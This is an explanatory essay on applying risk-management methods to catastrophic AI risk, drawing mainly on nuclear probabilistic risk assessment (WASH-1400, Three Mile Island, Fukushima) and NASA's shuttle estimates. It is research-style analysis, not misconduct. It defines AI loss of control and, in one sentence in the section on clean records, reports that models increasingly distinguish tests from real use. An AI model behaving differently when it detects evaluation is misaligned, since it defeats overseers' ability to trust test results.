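# Risk management and catastrophic AI risk: whether methods built on accident data can handle an unprecedented danger

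## What do risk managers mean by risk, and why apply the idea to AI catastrophe?

Risk management is the practice of deciding how much danger to accept from an activity and what to spend on reducing it. A risk manager lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how harmful each possibility is, compares the estimates with a limit, and adds protection where they exceed it. Nuclear engineers, aircraft makers, insurers and drug regulators all work in roughly this way, and in the last few years AI companies and governments have adopted the practice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. Some researchers think AI could kill a large share of humanity, or everyone. The older industries learned much of what they know from past accidents,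 but there has never been an AI catastrophe of this kind to learn from.

An AI catastrophe could result from misuse, an accident or a loss of human control. Misuse means using a system to do harm, for instance to develop a biological weapon. In an accident, nobody intends harm, but a system fails while many lives depend on it. Loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues define it, means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. Forecasters commonly define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 percent of humanity, and "extinction risk" as the probability that an event kills all humans. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) uses the broader term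 "existential risk", which also covers a decline from which humanity could never recover, and distinguishes a single decisive event from a catastrophe that builds up from smaller harms.

### The cycle and the formula

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides the risk-management cycle from international standards into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. In planning, for example, the operator of a waterworks that stores chlorine decides what the assessment covers and sets a limit, such as one chance in 100,000 per year of a leak that kills a neighbor. In identification, the operator lists hazards such as a corroded valve, a delivery truck backing into the tank, or a tired worker coupling a hose wrongly. Analysis estimates the likelihood and severity of each, and evaluation compares the results with the limit. If the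 risk exceeds the limit, the operator moves to mitigation. Under the standards, the operator should first design the danger out (store less chlorine), then add guards, and only then rely on warnings, because guards break and people ignore signs. The operator then estimates the risk again and repeats the loop until the risk is acceptable.

Risk managers set the limit before they estimate the risk because an operator who saw the estimate first could always set the limit just above it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts the cycle to the most capable AI models, likewise begins its analysis by defining a risk tolerance, though what that tolerance should be for AI is a separate and much harder question.

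The word "risk" itself varies a little between professions. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard of the International Organization for Standardization, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes pleasant surprises. Safety engineers narrow it to the probability and severity of harm to people. Security analysts often split it into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, carries that version over to AI. The engineers' definition is the one that matters most here, and in its simplest form it yields a formula:

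expected loss = probability × severity

A one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of a $1 million fire is an expected loss of $10,000 a year, so a sprinkler system that removes the danger pays for itself if it costs less than that. The same arithmetic applies at any scale. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, the same as a hazard certain to kill 8,000 people every year. Many people would refuse to treat those two as equivalent, and the standards do not require them to. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a risk need not be expressed as a single value, and that an analyst can present the full range of consequences with their probabilities, though somebody has to supply the probabilities in either case.

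### Two meanings of probability

Risk is easy to estimate in car insurance. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 drivers and knows from its records that 5 in every 100 make a claim in a given year, for $4,000 on average. The expected loss is $200 per driver, and the insurer charges that plus its costs and profit. It doesn't need to know which drivers will crash. If crashes are roughly independent, the number of claims will be within about 135 of 5,000 in about 19 years out of 20. Probability here means a recorded frequency, and a price based on such a record is called actuarial.

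There is no record of 100,000 similar years from which to estimate the chance that two particular governments will sign a particular treaty next year. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent is reporting a subjective probability, which measures how strongly they believe it will happen. One way to interpret that number is as a betting price. This person should consider ten cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the governments sign. Such numbers are not arbitrary, because over many forecasts one can check whether the events someone rated at 10 percent happened about one time in ten. That check is possible only if the outcomes become known and the forecasters survive to count them.

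Risk managers accept both kinds. ISO defines likelihood as the chance of something happening, whether people arrive at it objectively or subjectively, in words or in figures. So a belief about AI is a legitimate input to the cycle, and nobody breaks the rules by using one. The trouble is that the two kinds look identical once they are in the formula. The insurer's 5 percent would barely move if another thousand files arrived, while a forecaster's 5 percent on an AI catastrophe might become 1 or 20 after an afternoon's argument. (Even the insurer uses some judgment, in choosing which drivers count as similar. For AI the choice of comparable cases, the reference class, is most of the difficulty.)

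In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, and "uncertainty" for the rest. One of his examples is a champagne maker whose bottles sometimes burst. Nobody can tell which bottles will burst, but the proportion is nearly constant, so the maker can treat the loss as a cost of production. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has to rely on judgment, because the situation is close to unique. By Knight's definition, "the risk of AI extinction" is a misnomer. Later thinkers who treat all probability as degree of belief reply that the manufacturer still has to act on some odds, stated or not, and may as well state them.

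Policy analysts have since described a worse condition, deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities, the model for calculating them, or the full list of outcomes. AI catastrophe fits this description fairly well. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find loss of control implausible while others think outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible. They attribute the split to disagreements about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. These are disagreements about the model, so more careful calculation will not resolve them. The list of outcomes is also open. Ziosi and colleagues observe that a single AI risk may consist of a family of interacting scenarios, none of them dominant.

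### What a clean record can prove

AI has not yet caused deaths on a catastrophic scale. That is some evidence of safety, but statisticians can calculate how much, and it is less than most people expect.

If each trial of a device has the same unknown probability p of failure, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate reasonably consistent with such a record is the p that makes this chance 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, n trials would pass without a failure less than 5 percent of the time.

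If 1,500 people take a new drug and none has a bad reaction, doctors can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate of bad reactions is below 1 in 500. They cannot conclude with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000, let alone zero. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a bad outcome. If each trial lasts a year, that is roughly ten times as long as our species has existed.

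If each year counts as a trial, AI has had four trials without a catastrophe between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and late 2026. With so few trials the approximation breaks down, and solving the equation exactly rules out only annual catastrophe rates above about 53 percent. An older formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives a best guess instead of an upper bound. After n trials without a failure, it puts the chance that the next one fails at 1/(n + 2), which is one in six after four years and one in two before any trial. The one-half is not a serious forecast for an untried technology, because it comes entirely from the starting assumption that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. With a record as short as four years, the estimate still depends almost entirely on that assumption.

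Counting uses of AI instead of years would not satisfy the rule, which needs independent trials of the same thing. Hundreds of millions of people use these systems every week, so counting uses would bring the bound down to almost nothing. But a billion conversations with one model are closer to one trial repeated, and the next, more capable model is a different system. Bengio and colleagues also note that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so good behavior in tests may not carry over, a problem that drugs and parachutes do not present.

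Risk management relies on feedback to stay accurate over time. A car insurer learns from every crash and reprices the following year, but human extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. Anyone able to consult the historical record will therefore find no human extinctions in it, whether the danger was slight or humanity was lucky. Philosophers dispute how much this weakens past survival as evidence of safety, but it plainly makes humanity's record weaker evidence than the insurer's files. A catastrophe that most people survived would provide data, but nobody would accept such a catastrophe in order to learn from it. None of this suggests that the probability of extinction is high, since the record is too short either to support a high probability or to rule one out.

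### The language of threats and the language of risks

One reason to describe AI catastrophe in terms of risk is that decisions about it are urgent. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed. Risk management is a natural response because it involves making provisional estimates, taking graded precautions and revising both. The other reason is political, because the way states talk about the danger affects what kind of cooperation is possible between them.

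Scholars of international relations say that a political actor securitizes an issue by presenting it as a threat to the survival of something people value, and using that claim to justify urgent measures outside the usual rules (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025, *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*). This can succeed whether or not the danger is real. Olaf Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, identified a separate move in debates about climate change, which he called riskification. A speaker who riskifies points to the conditions that make harm possible and calls for long-term, precautionary governance of them, whereas one who securitizes points to a direct cause of harm and calls for defense against it.

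The fear that AI will help somebody build a biological weapon can be described as a threat or as a risk. Someone who describes it as a threat sees a hostile group close to getting a weapon and thinks the state must stop that group by any means it has, in secret if necessary. A description in terms of risk focuses on laboratories that sell synthetic DNA with too little screening and AI developers that release models with too few safeguards. The remedy is then tighter screening, required safeguards and a margin of safety, all maintained for decades.

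Washington already discusses AI in the language of both regulation and militarization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded twenty-five texts by American government bodies, scientific groups and news outlets. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20 percent of the coded passages and "militarization" under 2 percent. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the figures were about 3 and 11 percent, and China came up 696 times. The sample is small and hand-picked, and a national security commission is likely to write differently from a regulator. The study shows that the choice of language is open, but not which choice leads to better policy.

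Riskification may help states cooperate because it doesn't require an enemy. Rival states can agree to manage a shared risk without either one admitting to being the threat, and arrangements made through ordinary regulation may last after the initial alarm fades. Describing AI in terms of threats can instead encourage competition. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, which would be a poor way to reduce the danger if the danger is the technology itself. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that a risk framing is better suited to cooperation among many states. But in the history they recount, states first gave up biological weapons programs for national security reasons and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, so self-interested alarm can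 also lead to a treaty.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concede that framing a danger as a risk can make insecurity look like a permanent condition to live with. Climate politics offers a partial precedent. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) examines climate debates full of apocalyptic imagery and finds that they led mostly to piecemeal, technical risk management and rarely to exceptional measures. The paper argues that apocalyptic language and the language of risk management depend on each other, because visions of catastrophe lend authority to the modest administrative program that follows. If that is right, louder warnings about AI would not by themselves produce emergency action. But the argument is based on what people said about the climate, and it does not show whether emergency measures would have cut emissions faster.

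Critics raise two objections to treating AI catastrophe as a problem of risk management. The first is false precision, meaning that a figure for an unprecedented event hides how little evidence supports it. Ziosi and colleagues make a version of this objection when they warn that numerical scores, though easy to compare and add up, can compress uncertainty and mislead. The second is lost urgency, meaning that people stop feeling that anyone must prevent a possible extinction once it is listed in a risk register with a review date. Answering one objection would not settle the other, since people can be frightened into acting by a baseless number or remain unmoved by a sound one.

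## How do engineers estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened?

Nuclear engineers faced this problem in the early 1970s. American utilities had run water-cooled commercial reactors for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and no core had melted. By the 3/n rule, that record showed only that the meltdown rate was probably below 1 in 67 per reactor-year. With 100 reactors expected by about 1980, it could not rule out one or more meltdowns a year. So the engineers broke the accident into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve or a dead generator, which had happened often enough elsewhere that people had counted them. They then calculated the chance of a meltdown from the chances of these failures. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA.

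### A worst case without a probability

In 1957 Congress was preparing a law under which the government would cover part of the damage from a reactor accident, and it wanted to know how large that damage could be. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory responded with a report known as WASH-740. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the report estimated that a sudden loss of cooling water could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage if the emergency cooling and the containment building also failed. After polling experts, the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, estimated that each reactor had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of such an accident every year. It conceded that this was a guess and that nobody would ever be able to give the true number.

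The expected loss is 0.0034 deaths per reactor per year if each reactor's annual chance of the accident is one in a million, and 3.4 if it is one in a thousand. Nobody in 1957 could show which probability was closer to the truth, because no commercial reactor was running and engineers had few ways of predicting how often a complicated system would fail.

### Event trees and fault trees

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, was the first full attempt to supply the missing number. It was published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission that January. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. His team borrowed its two main tools, event trees and fault trees, from the Defense Department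 and NASA.

An event tree starts with one thing going wrong and follows the consequences forward. If a large cooling pipe breaks in a nuclear reactor, the analyst asks whether the safety systems have electric power, whether the emergency cooling delivers water, whether the sprays wash radioactive material out of the air, and whether the containment building holds. Each question splits the path in two, and the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. If such a pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, the core melts by this path once in a million reactor-years. The analyst adds up the rates for all the paths that end in a melted core to get the total.

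Four yes-or-no questions make sixteen paths, but some paths are impossible. Pumps cannot run without power, so on any path where the power has failed, the analyst sets the probability of pump failure to one. Rasmussen's team screened thousands of paths this way and found that a few accounted for most of the risk.

The event tree needs a probability that each system fails. Analysts calculate it with a fault tree, which works backward from the failure to its causes. One example in the study starts from the loss of electric power to the safety systems, which need alternating current to drive the equipment and direct current for the controls that switch it on. Losing either current is enough to cause the failure, so analysts connect the two causes with an "or" gate and add their probabilities. If each current fails one time in 1,000, the power fails about one time in 500.

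The plant gets alternating current from the public grid or from its own diesel generators, and loses it only if both are out. The analyst joins these two causes with an "and" gate and multiplies their probabilities. If the grid is down one time in 50 and the diesels fail to start one time in 20, both fail one time in 1,000. The analyst keeps breaking causes down until every branch ends in a failure with a known rate.

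Reactors had not run long enough to provide most of those rates. Rasmussen's team took them mainly from other industries, such as coal-fired power stations and chemical plants, which use similar pumps, pipes and valves. Specialists then raised some of the rates to allow for the radiation and hot steam of an accident. The team also included the chance of an operator making a mistake or a maintenance crew leaving something switched off. In many systems, these human causes mattered more than broken hardware.

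Most of the component rates were uncertain by a factor of 3 or 10 in either direction. To see how much this mattered, the team had a computer draw each rate at random from its range, calculate the system's failure probability, and repeat this many times. They reported the spread of the answers as the uncertainty of the result.

### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying probabilities at an "and" gate is correct only if the failures are independent. If a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core, and each fails independently once in 1,000 demands, both fail together once in a million demands. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flooded room or a technician who leaves both valves shut, then a shared cause disables both pumps once in 10,000 demands. That is a hundred times as often, even though each pump still fails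 only once in 1,000 demands.

Adding a third pump barely lowers the chance of losing them all if the same flood would reach it too. That chance stays at about one in 10,000, even though three independent failures would coincide only once in a billion demands. When a single event disables several components, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

Rasmussen's team considered common-cause failure the most uncertain part of its work. Earlier reliability studies had generally produced failure probabilities that were too low to match experience, and the team believed it would repeat the mistake unless it looked for dependencies at every stage. It searched the fault trees for components that shared an operator, a maintenance schedule or a harsh environment. The NRC study reported that its calculated system failure rates closely matched measured rates where those existed. The team left sabotage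 out of the total because it found no convincing way to estimate the probability of a deliberate attack.

### The study's headline figures

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 per year for 100 reactors. It expected most melts to kill nobody outside the plant. An accident killing 1,000 or more people soon afterward had a chance of 1 in 100 million per reactor-year, and the worst case it calculated, with 3,300 early deaths, about one in a billion. The executive summary set these figures beside more familiar dangers in the United States:

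| Event | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airplane crash | once in 2 years | once in 2,000 years |
| Fire | once in 7 years | once in 200 years |
| Hurricane | once in 5 years | once in 25 years |
| Earthquake | once in 20 years | once in 50 years |
| Meteorite | once in 100,000 years | once in 1,000,000 years |
| 100 nuclear reactors | once in 100,000 years | once in 1,000,000 years |

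An individual's yearly chance of dying was 1 in 4,000 from motor vehicles, 1 in 2 million from lightning, and 1 in 5 billion from reactor accidents.

These comparisons count only people who die soon after the accident and leave out later deaths from cancer. According to the same summary, the one-in-a-million accident would cause about 170 fatal cancers a year in an exposed population of 10 million, or about 5,000 in total if that rate lasted for thirty years. These extra deaths would be hard to detect because such a population already has 17,000 fatal cancers a year.

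### What the Lewis review found

Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, particularly its executive summary, and in 1977 the agency appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the tree method sound in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* and urged the NRC to use it more widely. The original study had identified a check-valve problem as the largest contributor to meltdown risk in one type of reactor, and by 1978 this finding had led operators to fix the problem wherever it applied.

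The reviewers also defended the use of judgment where data were lacking. They noted that racetrack odds are subjective probabilities, and that over many races the results match them remarkably well. Judgment was acceptable in WASH-1400 because engineers had applied it only to single steps of a kind they knew, and nobody had used it to estimate the probability of a meltdown as a whole.

Rasmussen's team had said that its probabilities might be off by a factor of 5 either way, which for a core melt means anything from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. Lewis and colleagues objected mainly to this factor, which they were sure was too small, though they could not say what the right one was.

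In one example, the study needed the chance that three neighboring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they slide into the core, would all fail to go in. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 demands. If failures were independent, all three rods would fail together once in a trillion demands. If instead 1 percent of single failures also involved the other two rods, the chance was one in a million. The study treated these figures as the lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is one in a billion.

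The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They considered the lower bound absurd, since nobody believed the rods were fully independent, yet it lowered the estimate by a factor of a thousand. The ordinary average of the same two numbers is about one in 2 million, 500 times higher than the study's figure.

There was also some direct evidence about the whole shutdown system. During a test, operators of an American-designed reactor in Germany had found their shutdown system inoperable. This was the only such case in 659 reactor-years, a rate of 0.0015 per reactor-year. With monthly tests, a fault goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is broken when needed is about 0.0015 × 2/52, or 6 in 100,000. Lewis and colleagues said this was four to five times the estimate in WASH-1400.

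A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 raised a different problem. Human error started the fire, which spread along electrical cables, some of them closer together than the rules allowed, and disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. A reader of WASH-1400 would not have identified fire as an important cause of accidents. But in an appendix, Rasmussen's team did estimate the chance that the Browns Ferry fire would have led to a meltdown, at 1 in 300.

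That calculation depended partly on four relief valves that stopped working after five and a half hours because the operators had used up the compressed air that powered them. The team assumed instead that the valves could have failed at any moment, and calculated a 63 percent chance that they would have failed sooner. The reviewers compared this to watching a car go 250 miles on a full tank and concluding that it has a 15 percent chance of going 500 on the next tank. Mistakes in the reasoning behind a probability are called model error, and varying the failure rates on a computer will not reveal them.

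Other errors pushed the estimate up. The study gave little credit to operators who improvise, although improvising operators had saved the reactor at Browns Ferry. Lewis and colleagues therefore could not say whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. In a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were. One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, went further and doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the meltdown rate was well below the limit that experience alone could establish.

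In 1975 the NRC welcomed the study as "a soundly based and impressive work". The commissioners took back much of that praise in January 1979, in a policy statement their chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). They withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said they did not regard the study's overall risk figure as reliable. Staff could still use the study's probabilities to compare one design or requirement with another, but no longer as the main basis for a regulatory decision. The commissioners still supported wider use of PRA, the method that had produced the figure.

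### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. A relief valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. The containment building held, and little radioactive material got out.

Defenders of WASH-1400 thought the accident vindicated it. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of the largest pipes, while Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed a great deal to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The study had also predicted that most meltdowns would cause few or no deaths outside the plant, which was true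 of this one.

The defense is good on the kinds of accident but weaker on the probability. American reactors had run for perhaps 400 reactor-years by then, so at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2 percent. Events that unlikely do sometimes happen, but this one should reduce confidence in the estimate.

Near misses offer another check, because they are much more common than meltdowns. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a 1982 NRC report that reviewed 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 52 significant incidents. For each, analysts estimated how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail as well. Three Mile Island ranked first and Browns Ferry second. Their estimated meltdown rate was well above that of WASH-1400, and the nuclear industry's safety institute replied that it was about 30 times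 too high. Near misses supplied more data but didn't settle the argument, because analysts still had to judge how close each incident had come to a meltdown.

### Predictions against actual meltdowns

By the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, roughly 3,600 of them in the United States. At 1 in 20,000, one would expect about 0.7 meltdowns worldwide. How many there were depends on the counting:

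| What is counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States only (Three Mile Island) | 1 | 1 in 3,600 |
| World, by accident (adding Chernobyl and Fukushima) | 3 | 1 in 4,800 |
| World, by reactor (three cores melted at Fukushima) | 5 | 1 in 2,900 |
| World, by reactor, with three smaller fuel-melting accidents | 8 | 1 in 1,800 |

In the smaller accidents, at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, only a small part of the fuel melted.

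The worldwide rate is about four times the prediction if Fukushima counts as one accident, which is within the factor of 5 that Rasmussen's team allowed, but about seven times the prediction and outside that range if its three reactors are counted separately. Fukushima is another example of the common-cause problem. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and less than an hour later the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. An analyst who had multiplied a small chance of losing the grid by a small chance of losing the diesels would have got a figure far too low, because the same earthquake caused both. WASH-1400 had considered tsunamis and dismissed them as a negligible risk, on the grounds that designers must allow for the largest wave they expect.

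Judging the study by the worldwide record is arguably unfair, because the study covered American water-cooled reactors and Chernobyl was a Soviet design of a very different type. For American reactors alone, the estimate implied about a 1 in 6 chance of at least one meltdown by 2011, so the one that occurred hardly refutes it. It doesn't confirm much either, because one meltdown in 3,600 reactor-years is statistically compatible with any rate from about 1 in 650 to 1 in 140,000 per reactor-year. Operators also changed their plants after each accident, so the rate has probably not stayed constant.

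### What survived

PRA spread quickly after the Three Mile Island accident, whose investigators recommended it. When the NRC asked about the danger from reactors near large populations, the industry carried out assessments of Indian Point, Limerick and Zion. In 1990 the NRC completed NUREG-1150, a successor to WASH-1400 that addressed several of the Lewis group's complaints. NUREG-1150 examined five plants separately, whereas WASH-1400 had examined two and extended the results to a hundred. Its estimates of core damage from failures inside the plant ranged from a few in a million to a few in ten thousand per year. The analysts used a formal procedure to question panels of experts, recorded the disagreements, and carried the uncertainty through to the final results. The NRC also had a committee of American and foreign specialists review the work, a step that had gone badly with WASH-1400.

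Regulators have relied on PRA most for comparing weaknesses. Comparisons hold up better than totals because errors that affect both sides equally cancel. If every pump in the data fails three times as often as the analyst thinks, each path that needs two independent pump failures is nine times as likely as calculated, but the order of those paths does not change. Errors may not cancel when an analyst compares a pump failure with a fire, because they have different sources, and no ranking can include a danger that the analyst left off the tree. The practical use of PRA also took time to settle. NRC (1994) set out to survey its staff's methods after an advisory committee complained that they were uneven and inconsistent. The NRC now uses the numbers alongside engineering judgment and does not decide a case on them alone.

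Defenders of the absolute figures reply that a ranking shows which weakness to fix first, but not when to stop fixing or whether the plant is safe enough to run. To decide those questions, a regulator needs a probability to compare with a limit. Rasmussen's team argued that the probability need not be precise, because a very small risk would still be small if the estimate were off by a factor of 10. The team's estimates were also close to the later ones in NUREG-1150, with overlapping ranges, although two calculations by similar methods could share the same mistakes.

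The accident record is better evidence for the defenders. Rasmussen's team made its estimate before any large commercial water-cooled reactor had melted, and by the main worldwide counts of meltdowns the estimate was too low by a factor of about four to seven. The error was larger than the team allowed for, at least if each melted core counts separately, but the estimate was still much closer than anyone could have got in 1975 from the 200 reactor-years of experience alone.

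## What did the space shuttle show about estimates made without enough failures?

WASH-1400 borrowed its event trees and fault trees partly from NASA, but NASA had mostly stopped calculating probabilities by the time it built the space shuttle, the reusable spacecraft that carried crews into orbit from 1981 to 2011. NASA's managers believed the chance of losing a shuttle was about a thousand times lower than its engineers thought. On January 28, 1986, the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on the program's 25th flight, killing all seven people aboard.

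### Why NASA stopped calculating

NASA tried quantitative risk analysis during Apollo. One study estimated the chance of success at less than 5 percent. According to Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, NASA's administrator felt that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. Apollo then landed six crews on the moon and lost nobody in space, which made the analysts look foolish.

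The Apollo analysts' numbers were poor. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain that the analysts had used cautious, high failure rates for the subsystems instead of average ones. If a spacecraft has ten systems that each fail on 1 percent of missions, and any failure ends the mission, the chance of success is about 90 percent. An analyst who cautiously enters 10 percent for each system gets about 35 percent. NASA could have asked for best guesses, but it dropped probabilistic risk analysis instead.

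Shuttle engineers listed every part whose failure could destroy the vehicle and wrote a justification for flying with it, but they did not estimate how often it would fail. NASA needed a probability only when it planned to launch Galileo, a Jupiter probe carrying plutonium, and had to consider a launch accident. Jones reports that the first study found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for solid-fuel boosters, the rockets that provide most of the thrust at liftoff. NASA set this record aside and assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, as a matter of "engineering judgment". The Air Force complained that there was "no quantitative justification at all" for these figures, and a study of the boosters' record suggested about 1 in 100. NASA's Johnson Space Center then did its own analysis and put the chance at 1 in 100,000. Paté-Cornell and Dillon found that NASA's experts had supplied that figure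 without any formal analysis to support it.

### Feynman's appendix

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to its report, he described estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle that ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. (Accounts of the official figure differ. A NASA director gave it as 1 in 10,000 in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, published in 1996.)

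Feynman started from the record of earlier rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Because that record included the early flights of each new design, he thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature rocket. With special care, 1 in 100 might be possible, but he doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

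The engineers also disagreed with one another. Those at the manufacturer of the shuttle's main engines estimated a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall center 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. Management again said 1 in 100,000. Feynman made his own rough estimate from the operating record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, equivalent to 500 missions, and had about 16 serious failures, only three of them in the second half of that time. If the next 250,000 seconds brought just one unexpected failure, that alone would mean a failure rate of 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

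The rubber O-rings that sealed the shuttle's booster joints had shown warning signs before their failure destroyed *Challenger*. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some of them, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when technicians cut it to a depth of one full radius, so officials said they had a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. A beam in a new bridge that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load does not have a safety factor of three.

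NASA's 1982 justification for flying with the booster's design left out much of this evidence. According to the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), the justification cited clean test firings and 1,076 successful joints on the Titan III rocket, but not a burst-test failure or the O-ring erosion that engineers had already seen on the Titan and on the second shuttle flight. NASA had few disasters to learn from, but it had many smaller failures. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later analysis showing that the near misses before 1986 could have indicated a much higher risk.

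### What one accident could prove

The shuttle flew 24 times without a loss before the *Challenger* accident. By the 3/n rule, that record ruled out only loss rates above about 1 in 8, so it was compatible with both the managers' figure and the engineers'.

The first loss came on the 25th flight. If the managers' rate of 1 in 100,000 were right, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights would be 1 − 0.99999^25, or 0.025 percent. At the engineers' rate of 1 in 100, it would be 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22 percent. The accident therefore favors the engineers' figure by a factor of roughly 900. Someone who had been 99 percent sure of the managers' figure, and had given the engineers' figure the other 1 percent, should have become 90 percent sure of the engineers' figure after the accident.

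But the accident did not show that 1 in 100 was right, because the chance of exactly one loss in 25 flights is about 20 percent whether the rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. A single failure can discredit an absurdly low estimate, but it can't show which of the reasonable estimates is correct.

The second shuttle lost was *Columbia*, which broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003 because a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had punctured its wing during launch. The shuttle's final record was two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights was about 39 percent at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers' rate.

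### NASA's later estimates

After *Challenger*, NASA slowly returned to probabilistic risk assessment. Many people there still considered it too expensive, and too subjective for a vehicle with such a short history. The agency's published estimates fell for ten years and then rose again:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of losing a shuttle, per flight |
| --- | --- |
| Managers, before *Challenger* | 1 in 100,000 |
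| Working engineers, before *Challenger* | about 1 in 100 |
| NASA officials, 1988 | 1 in 50 |
| Study for the Galileo launch | 1 in 78 |
| First PRA of a whole mission, 1995 | 1 in 76 to 1 in 230 |
| NASA, 1998 | 1 in 254 |
| NASA, shortly before *Columbia* | 1 in 123 |
| Actual losses, 1981 to 2011 | 1 in 68 |

The figures for 1988, 1998 and the years just before the *Columbia* accident come from The New York Times (2005), and those for Galileo and 1995 come from Paté-Cornell and Dillon.

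In the program's last year, NASA analyst Hamlin used the final version of the shuttle's probabilistic risk assessment to calculate the risk of earlier flights (*Shuttle Risk Progression*, 2011). Hamlin found that the risk had barely fallen over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. Most of the improvement came in steps after the two accidents. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives Hamlin's estimate for the first flight as 1 in 12, and the risk on the early flights that followed was about 1 in 10.

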